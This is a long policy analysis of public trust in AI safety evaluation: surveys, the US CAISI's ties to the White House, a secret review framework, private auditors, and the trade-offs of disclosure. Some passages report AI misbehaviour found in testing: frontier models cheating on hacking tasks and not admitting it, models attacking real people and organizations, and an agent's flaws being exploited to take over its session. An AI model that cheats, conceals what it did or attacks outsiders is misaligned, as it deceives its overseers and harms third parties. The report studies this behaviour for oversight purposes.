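| Country | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred author of the rules |
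|---|---|---|
| Britain | Strong | Government |
| Germany | Strong | Government |
| United States | Strong | Government |
| Brazil | Somewhat weaker | Technology firms, slightly |
| South Africa | Somewhat weaker | No significant preference |
| India | Modest | No significant preference |
| China | Not statistically significant | Government, more than in any other country |

People with more confidence in their national government preferred government authorship more strongly than those with less. People who trusted technology companies preferred it less strongly, though even they leaned slightly toward the government. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned these comparisons and describe them as exploratory. Trust in government did not predict whether people wanted AI regulated at all, so people who distrust their government may want regulation just as much but have less faith in officials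 to do it.

The small preference for government authorship is also less certain than the preference for safety. Respondents saw the survey's three fields in random order, and compared with the first field they saw, the preference was about four points stronger in the second and about three points stronger in the third. Since it averaged about three points across all three, it must have been close to zero in the first. People may have formed the preference, or at least strengthened it, as they answered.

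Participants in that experiment could choose only between officials and technology firms. Gallup also included independent experts when it asked Americans who should test AI systems before release. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to do the testing, 48% wanted the government, and 37% wanted each company. When asked who should create the rules, 54% named the government. The two studies are compatible, since someone can want officials to write the rules and outside experts to check whether companies meet them.

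These figures give only limited support to the claim that Americans prefer independent experts to government testers. The three shares add up to 157%, so respondents could choose more than one tester, and at least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government. Gallup did not ask them to rank the two. The wording also favored the experts, because "independent" and "expert" are positive words and "government" is not. Some respondents who chose independent experts could even have had government scientists in mind, since a scientist at CAISI may be an expert and they may have considered her independent.

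The 72% in the Gallup poll also does not show support for auditors hired by AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices, and supporters of private auditing could cite the Gallup figure. But an expert whom the developer chooses and pays is less independent than most respondents probably had in mind. In the British experiment, commercial third parties won less approval than the government. A poll that asked about "auditors paid by AI companies" might well produce a different ranking.

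### Vaccine approval under a president with a stake in it

Experiments on COVID-19 vaccines offer the closest tested parallel to political influence over an AI evaluator. In 2020, Americans had to decide whether to trust a product that few could assess themselves. A government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was to review it, while President Trump publicly promised quick results before an election.

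*Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,971 American adults on July 9, 2020, before any vaccine was available. Each participant saw five pairs of imaginary vaccines and chose one or neither from each pair. The table shows how much changing one feature of a vaccine affected the probability that people chose it.

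| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 90% effective instead of 50% | +16 |
| 70% effective instead of 50% | +7 |
| Serious side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 people instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends it instead of Trump | +9 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) recommends it instead of Trump | +6 |
| Joe Biden recommends it instead of Trump | +2 (not significant) |
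| FDA emergency authorization instead of full approval | −3 |
| Developed in China instead of the United States | −13 |

The type of approval made little difference. An emergency authorization requires less evidence than a full approval, yet it lowered support for a vaccine by only three points. Replacing Trump's recommendation with the CDC's raised support by nine points, slightly more than raising the vaccine's efficacy from 50% to 70% did. If people respond to AI testing in the same way, they will care more about who vouches for a model than about how thoroughly it was reviewed. Their trust would then be poorly calibrated, because they would respond to a cursory review much as they would to a thorough one. But both types of approval came from the FDA, so the experiment can't show how much people valued having a review at all.

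Kreps and colleagues also didn't test a vaccine without a recommendation, so the nine-point difference could mean that the CDC attracted people, that Trump put them off, or both. *Endorsements vs. information* (2025) reports an experiment from October 2020 that can separate these effects. Participants said how likely they would be to get a free vaccine with fast-track approval and mild side effects. Some read that a named person or group had endorsed it, and others read nothing about endorsements.

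Trump's endorsement lowered the share of people willing to be vaccinated by more than nine points and divided them by party. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious diseases, raised it by 5.5 points without a partisan split. Both men worked for the federal government, so a government endorsement can raise or lower confidence in a product depending on whether it comes from a specialist or an elected leader.

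This is a warning for an AI evaluator with close ties to any president, since Biden's recommendation in the July experiment did not do significantly better than Trump's. It also suggests that the loss need not depend on what the evaluator finds, because the imaginary vaccine was equally safe and effective whoever endorsed it.

The effect of timing is harder to assess because Kreps and colleagues varied the type of approval but not its date, and much of the political argument in 2020 was about dates. *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors* reports that prominent Democrats doubted Trump's assurances that a safe vaccine would be ready by Election Day and suggested that he might sacrifice safety to win votes. In polls collected in *Confidence and Receptivity for COVID-19 Vaccines*, 75% of people worried about the safety of fast-tracking, and just 33% were confident that the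 FDA would approve only a safe vaccine. Yet in another American survey, 59% agreed that giving more people access outweighed the risks of going faster.

The polls show that many people worried about haste, but not how many would have refused a vaccine because it was approved a week before an election. For AI, the equivalent would be a review that ended just in time for a launch the president had promised. Because Executive Order 14409 sets no minimum length for a review, people could suspect officials of rushing for political reasons even if the officials had finished their work properly.

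Reputation may matter more than whether an endorser belongs to the government. *Assessing WHO's influence* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment with about 3,300 people in Canada, Japan and the United States in the fall of 2020. Endorsements from an international agency (the WHO), a national agency (the CDC), a university (Oxford) and a private foundation (the Gates Foundation) all made people willing to be vaccinated sooner, by similar amounts. The WHO's endorsement added less when other respected bodies had already endorsed the vaccine. A second AI evaluator may likewise add less to public trust than the first, even if it finds as many faults.

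The parallel has limits. The endorsers recommended that people take a vaccine, whereas AI evaluators don't recommend that anyone use a model. Refusing a vaccine also affects a person's health, and few people face such a choice about a chatbot. Most importantly, Americans already had opinions about Trump, Fauci and the CDC, but most have probably never heard of CAISI, so its connection to the president could become the main thing they learn about it.

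### CAISSI and the White House

That connection became closer in 2026. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department. Around April, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. The officials were Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

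In November, the Associated Press reported a similar arrangement in a story that ABC News carried. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

CAISI was already in a weak position. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST, its parent agency, has also been acting director. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. An evaluator with few staff, no permanent director and an insecure budget is poorly placed to resist pressure from any source.

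Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The reports describe who answers to whom, but don't show that anyone has changed a finding. CAISSI was never as independent as a court, because it answered to the Commerce secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure. But it had some distance from the White House, which gave technical staff a chance to settle their conclusions before political advisers had an interest in them.

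Others see advantages in the new arrangement. Staff who work near the president may get more attention and money, and a finding about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, it relied on national security powers that CAISSI doesn't have. An evaluator close to the White House might therefore protect the public better but be trusted less. That depends on how officials use their access, which outsiders can't observe.

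Trust in a White House evaluator would depend partly on party loyalty. Trump's endorsement of a vaccine divided people by party, and an evaluator in his White House might reassure some of his supporters while alarming his opponents. Those reactions could reverse after an election, much as the two parties' confidence in government regulation of AI moved in opposite directions after 2024. A developer that relied on a White House evaluator for its reputation could therefore gain or lose credibility with each party's supporters when the president changed, even if its models stayed the same.

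Congress could reduce the problem by establishing CAISI in law and giving it its own budget and a director with a fixed term. A majority of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported making the center permanent. Permanence would make it harder to replace a director or redirect the staff unnoticed, though it wouldn't by itself keep politicians out of the center's work.

### First access for Washington

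A second dispute concerned British testing. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the administration's stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners got them.

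The administration dropped the request within weeks. Developers could again give Britain early access without a conflict with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives had commented when the story appeared.

The episode changes how to interpret the companies' reported refusals to share new models with Britain. If a developer refused because its own government asked it to, the refusal is almost no evidence about the model. A British customer who heard only that OpenAI had withheld a model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

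There was a reasonable argument for the request. A model that is unusually good at hacking can find weaknesses in the software that runs banks and power grids, and each group with access is another possible source of leaks. But the British evaluators were partners who had tested American models for years, and the request gave one government control over whether another could check its conclusions.

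A second evaluator is valuable because it may catch what the first one missed. If two evaluators each overlook one in five faulty models, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one faulty model in 25 will get past both. The benefit is smaller if they share methods and blind spots, which is likely for two institutes that work closely together. But British staff have different managers and political leaders, so pressure on the American evaluators wouldn't automatically reach them. This protection depends on the British being able to test without Washington's permission.

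### One agency for the threshold and the verdict

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA director authority over both the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model" and the decision about which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, the Federation of American Scientists argues that giving one official both roles makes the framework less credible, because no outsider with the right technical knowledge can catch a mistake.

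Many regulators both write and enforce rules, but this arrangement is unusual because the threshold is secret. When a regulator publishes its standard, a company or a scientist can check decisions against it and object to any that don't match. Here, an outsider who learned that a model was not covered couldn't tell whether the model had scored far below the threshold or just below it, or whether the threshold had moved.

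The federation proposes handing the assessment to federally funded research and development centers, nonprofit institutions that work mainly for government agencies. Its examples include MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure facilities and staff who know the field, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, though the federation considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts with the Defense Department.

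Those contracts are also a weakness of the proposal. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the assessor would depend on the same department as the agency whose judgment it was checking. It would be well protected from pressure by developers, but less so from pressure by officials. It could still improve the work by catching honest technical errors. To reassure people who distrust the government, the reviewers would need income from outside it.

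### Auditors the companies hire

The administration's other answer is to bring in private auditors. On December 3, the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the six companies that signed September's voluntary accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
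|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its commitments |

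The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish their work. Oddly, companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have internal standards for their safety controls. Without an outside standard, an auditor could end up checking whether a company follows its own rules, and a favorable report would not show that the company's models were safe.

Whoever pays the auditor has influence over it. A developer that dislikes a strict auditor can hire another one next year, and auditors who want to keep their clients know this. Without lying, an auditor can choose which questions to pursue or describe a serious weakness as an area for improvement. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but in the United States those auditors work under legal duties, published standards and inspections by a separate oversight board. The December commitments include no comparable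 protection.

Private auditors can find problems that evaluators of a single model can't. Someone who spends months inside a company could check whether managers overruled safety staff, employees followed the security rules, and engineers fixed the faults found in earlier tests. Private audits may also cover companies that government testing has not reached. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five developers with government testing agreements. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

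The German experiment suggests that this wider view might do less for public trust than a test of the product. For high-risk uses, Kahdan and colleagues found that participants considered a certificate for the AI application more trustworthy than one for its development process or the company's management system. A certificate for the management system worked best only for low-risk uses. If the public regards frontier models as risky, a report on a company's internal controls could be valuable to regulators without increasing most users' trust.

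### The case for government testers

Government evaluators have some advantages that an outside firm would struggle to match, such as access to intelligence about what attackers can already do. Evaluators need this information to judge whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen more dangerous. Intelligence agencies hold much of it and can't share it with just any company that has an auditing contract. Without it, an evaluator might miss a model that supplies the one step attackers lacked, or overstate the danger of a model that only repeats what attackers already know.

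The same secrecy makes that advantage hard to turn into trust. If officials can't explain how they reached a conclusion, people have to judge it by the agency's reputation. A classified assessment from the NSA may satisfy people who already trust the agency, but it gives others no reason to change their minds. Publishing the types of tests and the general standard would help, and officials could still keep the details of an attack secret.

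Government evaluators also take no fee from the developer, so they don't lose a client when they report a fault. This may partly explain why British participants preferred the government to a commercial certifier. But the developer still has some power over them because early access is voluntary. A company that found CAISI too harsh could give it less time with the next model or a less capable version, just as it could change auditors. The government would be fully free of this pressure only if the law required access.

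Officials also have interests of their own. The administration wants American companies to lead the world in AI, and federal agencies use those companies' products. An evaluator whose superiors want a company to succeed may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses it, even though the company doesn't pay the evaluator. A private auditor could be more candid than a government evaluator about a policy the White House favors, but less candid about a company the auditor wants as a client.

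The last advantage is public accountability. Congress can question CAISSI's leaders, change its budget and rewrite its mandate, and in August members began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. Voters can also replace the officials who direct it. A private auditor answers mainly to its client and, if something goes badly wrong, perhaps to a court. But elected officials can use their authority over an evaluator to protect their own plans as easily as to protect the public, and voters can do little to hold an evaluator accountable if they can't see its work.

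Government and independent evaluators could make up for each other's weaknesses. Government staff could test for weapons and cyberattacks, where secret knowledge matters most, while outside experts examined risks to children, privacy and health that the official tests leave out. An independent panel with security clearances could review a sample of the classified work. At least a fifth of Americans in the Gallup survey wanted both the government and independent experts to test AI, but the survey didn't cover how the two would divide the work or which one people would believe if they disagreed.

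## What the public is told about the results

A developer can be open with a government while telling the public almost nothing. Evaluators may get a model with its safeguards removed, question the people who built it and write a detailed report, while the public gets one sentence in a launch announcement. If the report stays inside the government, its findings can't reassure or warn anyone else. Because "transparency" can mean openness with either the government or the public, a company can truthfully call itself transparent when only a few officials have learned anything.

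### Five levels of disclosure

The public may learn only that a test took place, or it may also learn about the method, the findings, the developer's changes and the decision to release the model. Each piece of information supports a different conclusion.

| What the public learns | What an outsider can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A test took place | Evaluators had some access to the model | How hard they looked and what they found |
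| The method | Which dangers they looked for, and how thoroughly | How the model performed |
| The findings | How the model performed on those tests | Whether the product on sale still has the same faults |
| What the developer changed | Whether testing led to a safer product | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| The release decision and the reasons for it | Who accepted the remaining risk, and why | Whether they judged it correctly |

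Suppose evaluators give an unreleased model 100 tasks involved in attacking a water company, and it completes 30. The developer adds a safeguard, the evaluators repeat the test, the model completes 6, and the developer releases it. People who hear only that the government tested the model can't tell whether it completed none of the tasks or 90 of them. Publishing only the first score would make the product look worse than it is, while publishing only the second would leave out how much the testing achieved. Even with both scores, the public wouldn't know why anyone considered 6 low enough.

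The score also means little unless readers know how the test was run. Six completed tasks out of 100 is a good result if experts spent weeks trying to get the model to comply, but a poor one if they asked it only once.

### The pause in CAISI's public reports

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In late 2024, under its original name, it released joint reports with UK AISI on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4. According to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI considered V4 the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, but about eight months behind the leading American ones.

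On June 9, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. According to the account, CAISI would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

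Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about these reports on June 30 (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He credited the center with showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones, and didn't base his case mainly on public trust.

Such publications continued. In July, CAISI and UK AISI released their findings on the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). NIST later posted material on GLM-5.3, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released in August. The pause was therefore either short or narrower than first reported.

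CAISI has ordinary reasons to treat Chinese models differently. Anyone can download and test a model whose weights are public, and CAISI doesn't depend on Chinese companies' goodwill for future access. But if the pause still applies to American models, Americans can learn more from their government about a Chinese model than about the American chatbots they use.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models by August 1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The executive order classified the tests of hacking ability but not the framework, so outside experts expected to see the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White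 House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The order did not require the administration to publish them.

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that often challenges the government in court, filed a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the arrangement (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On September 1 it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that the public can't see how officials decide which models to approve.

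Twenty-eight organizations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. They argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that secrecy threatened public trust in the government's oversight and put smaller laboratories at a disadvantage. The claim about smaller laboratories is easier to support, since a company can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen. The claim about trust is a prediction, and the letter cites no evidence that trust had fallen.

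The government's first response to the lawsuit was 132 pages long and almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026) noted in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) reviewed the matter in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders didn't know, among other things, whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

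On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it found in response to a narrower version of the request. It gave Protect Democracy a list of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes.

| Records withheld | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged government discussions |
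| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Privileged government discussions |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. No version of the framework had been published by early December.

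The listed messages approved partners for access to a covered model before its release, and the earliest is dated June 25. Officials therefore seem to have been running part of the process five weeks before they finished the framework.

The government cited FOIA's national security exemption, which applies only to classified information, but the official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been careless. The government also has to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and it told Protect Democracy that none of the 60 pages contained such a part. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments.

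Even if Protect Democracy wins, most of the public's questions about particular models will remain unanswered. The framework describes how reviews are supposed to work, so publishing it would disclose part of the method but not how any model had performed.

### What Britain and the developers disclose

In Britain, the public has learned of results that developers would probably have preferred to keep quiet. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models UK AISI had tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked. Two weeks later, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during UK AISI's tests.

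Readers of these reports learn what the evaluators found and, in the second report, whose models produced those results. This is far more than they would learn from an announcement that a test took place. But the developers still decide what to change and when to launch.

British openness also has no firm legal basis. In September the prime minister committed Britain to work toward standards under which companies develop the most capable systems with "appropriate transparency", according to UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). UK AISI said it would contribute to these standards but was not seeking to impose requirements. A developer could reasonably argue that "appropriate" transparency means a summary it has approved.

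OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld new models from UK AISI within two months of the unflattering reports. The White House had asked them to, so the timing is poor evidence of retaliation. Readers still can't tell whether evaluators who rely on voluntary access have softened their findings.

Developers publish their own accounts of the testing, often in system cards. Some describe both a finding and the change that followed, which lets readers see what the testing achieved. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

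However, OpenAI chose which example to publicize, and a flaw fixed in a day reflects better on a company than one it decides to tolerate. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 dispute has the same limitation. Anthropic told the public that CAISI researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong, and it had an obvious interest in saying so. The company may have reported their view accurately, but a published statement from CAISI would have let people check.

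Evaluators may not always be free to correct a developer. According to Axios, the American framework was expected to set nondisclosure requirements for the government's access to models. These requirements protect trade secrets, but depending on their wording, they could also stop an official from objecting to a misleading system card.

### The case for secrecy

A detailed report on a dangerous model can help attackers. Suppose evaluators find that a model gives reliable help with four of the five steps needed to make a toxin, but makes an error in the fifth. If the report named the steps, an attacker would know to use the model for those four and look elsewhere for the fifth. If it described how the evaluators got past the model's safeguards, anyone could use the same method until the developer fixed the problem.

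Attackers can experiment with a model once it is on sale, so they would learn little from some published findings. But government evaluators may know more than most attackers about which step is difficult, and their conclusions could save an attacker months of trial and error. A weakness can also remain exploitable after the model it was found in is replaced, because other developers may use similar safeguards.

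Publishing the tests can also make them less useful. If a developer knows the 200 questions that evaluators ask about dangerous pathogens, it can train its model to refuse those questions. The model's score improves, but a user who words a question differently still gets an answer. Scores can also improve without any intent to cheat, because published questions can end up in the text that companies collect from the internet to train models.

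This argument applies more to the test questions than to the test's subject or the standard a model has to meet. Learner drivers know that they will have to park, but not which street the examiner will choose. Publishing a threshold carries some risk, since a developer could try to keep its model's score just below it. But if the tests measure danger well, the threshold should encourage developers to do that. The risk is greater if a developer can lower the score without making the model less dangerous.

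The case for withholding the names of trusted partners is also fairly strong. The government says it drew them from developers' confidential customer lists, and thieves could use the names to find organizations that hold an unreleased model. But it is less clear why officials can't publish the criteria for choosing partners or the name of the office that chooses them.

### Publishing part of the results

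The 28 organizations that wrote to the president accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions of the framework, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Publishing these would let outsiders judge whether the review was serious without revealing how to defeat a safeguard. Developers that officials hadn't briefed would also learn what to expect.

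Delaying publication could solve part of the problem with releasing findings. Software security researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. AI evaluators could do the same, then release the general finding, the developer's response and the date of the fix. This works less well for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because the developer can't repair their copies. It also doesn't suit a danger that comes from the model's knowledge and has no known fix.

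Evaluators could also regularly publish how many evaluations found a serious problem, how many problems developers fixed, and how often a developer launched a model despite an evaluator's objections. These totals would contain nothing an attacker could use. Because there are so few large developers, a total might reveal which company had the problem, which could make companies less willing to cooperate. That would be a commercial objection to publishing, and officials should not present it as a national security concern.

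When some results have to stay secret, outside experts with security clearances could read the full results and publish an opinion on whether they support the evaluators' conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a version of this that uses federally funded research centers. People would still have to trust experts whose evidence they couldn't see, so a panel that included known critics of the government and the companies would probably reassure more people than a panel of their contractors.

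### When disclosure earns trust and when it costs trust

In Verasight's June survey, 89% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, including 55% who strongly supported it. Strong support was higher among people aged 65 and over (63%) than among those under 30 (47%). The question was about companies and didn't mention any risk from publication, so the survey doesn't show whether people would want the government to publish a finding that could help an attacker. It also doesn't show how people would react to the test results.

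Research on governments gives some support to the idea that openness builds trust. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (Wang and Guan, 2023) combined earlier studies of transparency and trust in government and found a positive relationship on average, although the individual studies disagreed. This average is a weak guide to AI testing, because publishing a city budget is very different from publishing evidence that a product could help someone build a weapon. In studies that only ask people how open they think their government is, trust may also come first, since people who trust a government are more likely to consider it open.

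Honesty can also reduce trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reported 13 experiments in which participants consistently trusted people and organizations that disclosed using AI at work less than those that disclosed nothing. What they disclosed apparently reduced trust more than their honesty increased it. The experiments didn't involve safety tests, but a developer that publicly reports a fault in its system faces a similar problem, because readers learn about the fault as well as the developer's honesty.

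Schilke and Reimann also found that exposure by a third party damaged trust more than voluntary disclosure did. Suppose that admitting a fault lowers public trust in an AI developer by 5 points, while exposure by a journalist lowers it by 12. A developer that cares only about its reputation will admit the fault if the chance of exposure is above 5 in 12, or about 42%. Developers therefore have more reason to admit faults when evaluators can publish what they find than when evaluators must keep quiet, because exposure is more likely.

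The effect of a bad result also depends on what people expected. After reading that the model completed 6 of 100 attack tasks, someone who had assumed that every model on sale was harmless would rightly trust it less, while someone who had expected it to complete most of them would be relieved. If evaluators found a fault and the developer repaired it, the news is also evidence that the testing works.

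The more test results a government keeps secret, the less the public can infer when a developer publishes nothing. Suppose 80 of 100 models are sound and 20 have a serious fault, and developers publish a test result only if it is good. If all developers are free to publish, only the 20 faulty models will have no published result. Now suppose the government forbids publication for half of the sound models and half of the faulty ones. The models without a published result then include 40 sound ones and all 20 faulty ones, so readers should put the chance that any one of them is faulty at one in three. If the government forbids all publication, the chance is one in five for every model, the same as before testing. A total ban therefore protects the developers of faulty models and prevents other developers from showing that theirs are sound.

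Unfavorable reports can also make an evaluator more credible. Suppose an independent evaluator publishes a damaging finding in 40% of cases, and one that protects developers does so in 10%. A reader who thought the two kinds equally likely should put the chance that an evaluator is independent at 80% after seeing it publish one damaging report. Suppose also that 80 of 100 models are sound, and that an independent evaluator approves only those 80 while the other kind approves all 100. The damaging report then raises the chance that a model the evaluator later approves is sound from 89% to 95%. UK AISI's finding that all five models cheated may therefore have lowered trust in those models while giving people a better reason to believe UK AISI when it reports that a model did well.

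## What happens when people use a tested system, or when it fails

Most people who hear about a test or certificate do so before they have used the system. Once they use it, they can judge for themselves the things they can see. If it then performs badly, the earlier assurance may have made matters worse by raising their expectations. Psychologists call the gap between expected and actual performance an *expectation violation*.

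### Certified systems that perform badly

The most direct evidence comes from an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers varied whether the system was certified and whether it was reliable. The figures below come from *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the research by the company OwnYourAI, so they should be read with some caution.

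Before people used the system, their trust averaged 3.53 for certified versions and 3.19 for uncertified ones. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, that difference equals about nine points on a 100-point scale, close to the effect of labels in other experiments. People were also less ready to keep an eye on the system when it had a certificate (vigilance scores of 3.67 against 3.87).

The certificate's effects on trust and vigilance faded with use. After people had used the system, its reliability was the strongest predictor of both, and the certificate had no direct effect on either. It still affected trust indirectly, because an unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate.

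Suppose, for example, that people expect a certified system to be right 90% of the time and an uncertified one 80%, but both turn out to be right 60% of the time. The certified system falls short of expectations by 30 points and the uncertified one by 20. If trust drops by half a point for each point of shortfall, the certified system loses 15 points of trust and the uncertified one loses 10. In a statistical model, the extra five-point loss is the certificate's indirect effect on trust, which works through expectations. Any other effect the certificate has on trust is its direct effect.

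The evidence that disappointment lowered trust is weaker than the evidence that reliability mattered. The researchers could control who saw a certificate but not who felt disappointed, and someone who had lost trust for another reason might also report that the system had fallen short.

Among people with an unreliable system, those who had seen a certificate also followed correct advice more often. OwnYourAI describes this as more appropriate reliance, which seems too generous. Appropriate reliance also requires people to reject wrong advice, and anyone who follows more advice of every kind will follow more correct advice too. If a system gives 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, a person who accepts half of them at random follows 30 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. If she accepts 70% at random, she follows 42 correct and 28 wrong, even though she is no better at telling them apart.

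### Money entrusted to a robo-advisor

People's trust scores can also fail to match their behavior before anything has gone wrong. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it a financial advisor should invest. One group got an AI advisor, FinBot, with no information about quality checks. A second group read that TÜV, a German certification body best known for inspecting cars, had certified FinBot, and a third read that a mathematical proof had verified it. A fourth group got a certified human advisor.

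This kind of verification proves that a property holds for every possible input, whereas testing checks only a finite number of cases. It could show, for example, that FinBot never recommends a risky portfolio to anyone who has asked for a safe one. But the proof would cover only that property, so FinBot could still pick poor investments.

| Advisor | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
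|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, verified by proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither certification nor verification significantly changed trust in FinBot. Investments also did not differ significantly between the three versions of FinBot, whether the researchers compared averages or ranks. The data therefore barely support Tausch and colleagues' suggestion that seals might influence behavior without people noticing. The median investment was €15,000 higher with verification than without any check, but many participants chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few people choosing a different round sum can shift the median a long way. Because the sums varied so widely, the true average effect of verification could plausibly lie anywhere from a decrease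 of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000.

Reading that FinBot had been formally verified made people feel they understood it better. They rated their own understanding at 3.30 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.95 among those who had read nothing about quality checks. Yet the materials explained formal verification only briefly, and few people know the concept. A government test could also make people more confident that they know what a model can do, when they have learned only that somebody examined it.

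Half the participants then read that the advisor had made 10% a year on their money over five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. Those who lost money trusted the advisor far less and rated its dependability at 3.42 out of 7, compared with 4.91 among those who made money. Although both groups had read that the market was partly responsible, they treated this one investment result as better evidence about the advisor than a certificate or a proof.

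The researchers expected the certified and verified advisors to lose more trust after a failure than the unchecked one, but the results didn't clearly show this. Trust fell by somewhat different amounts across the four groups, though no two advisors differed significantly. The human advisor may have lost the most trust.

This result seems to conflict with the bacteria experiment, perhaps because the certificate raised trust there but not here. FinBot's certificate may therefore have created no extra expectations to disappoint. The wording could explain why. People who saw the certified FinBot also read that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and those who saw the verified one read a similar caveat. Such a caveat might prevent both the early gain in trust and the later backlash, but the experiment can't confirm this because nobody saw a version without it.

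### Warnings that change opinions more than decisions

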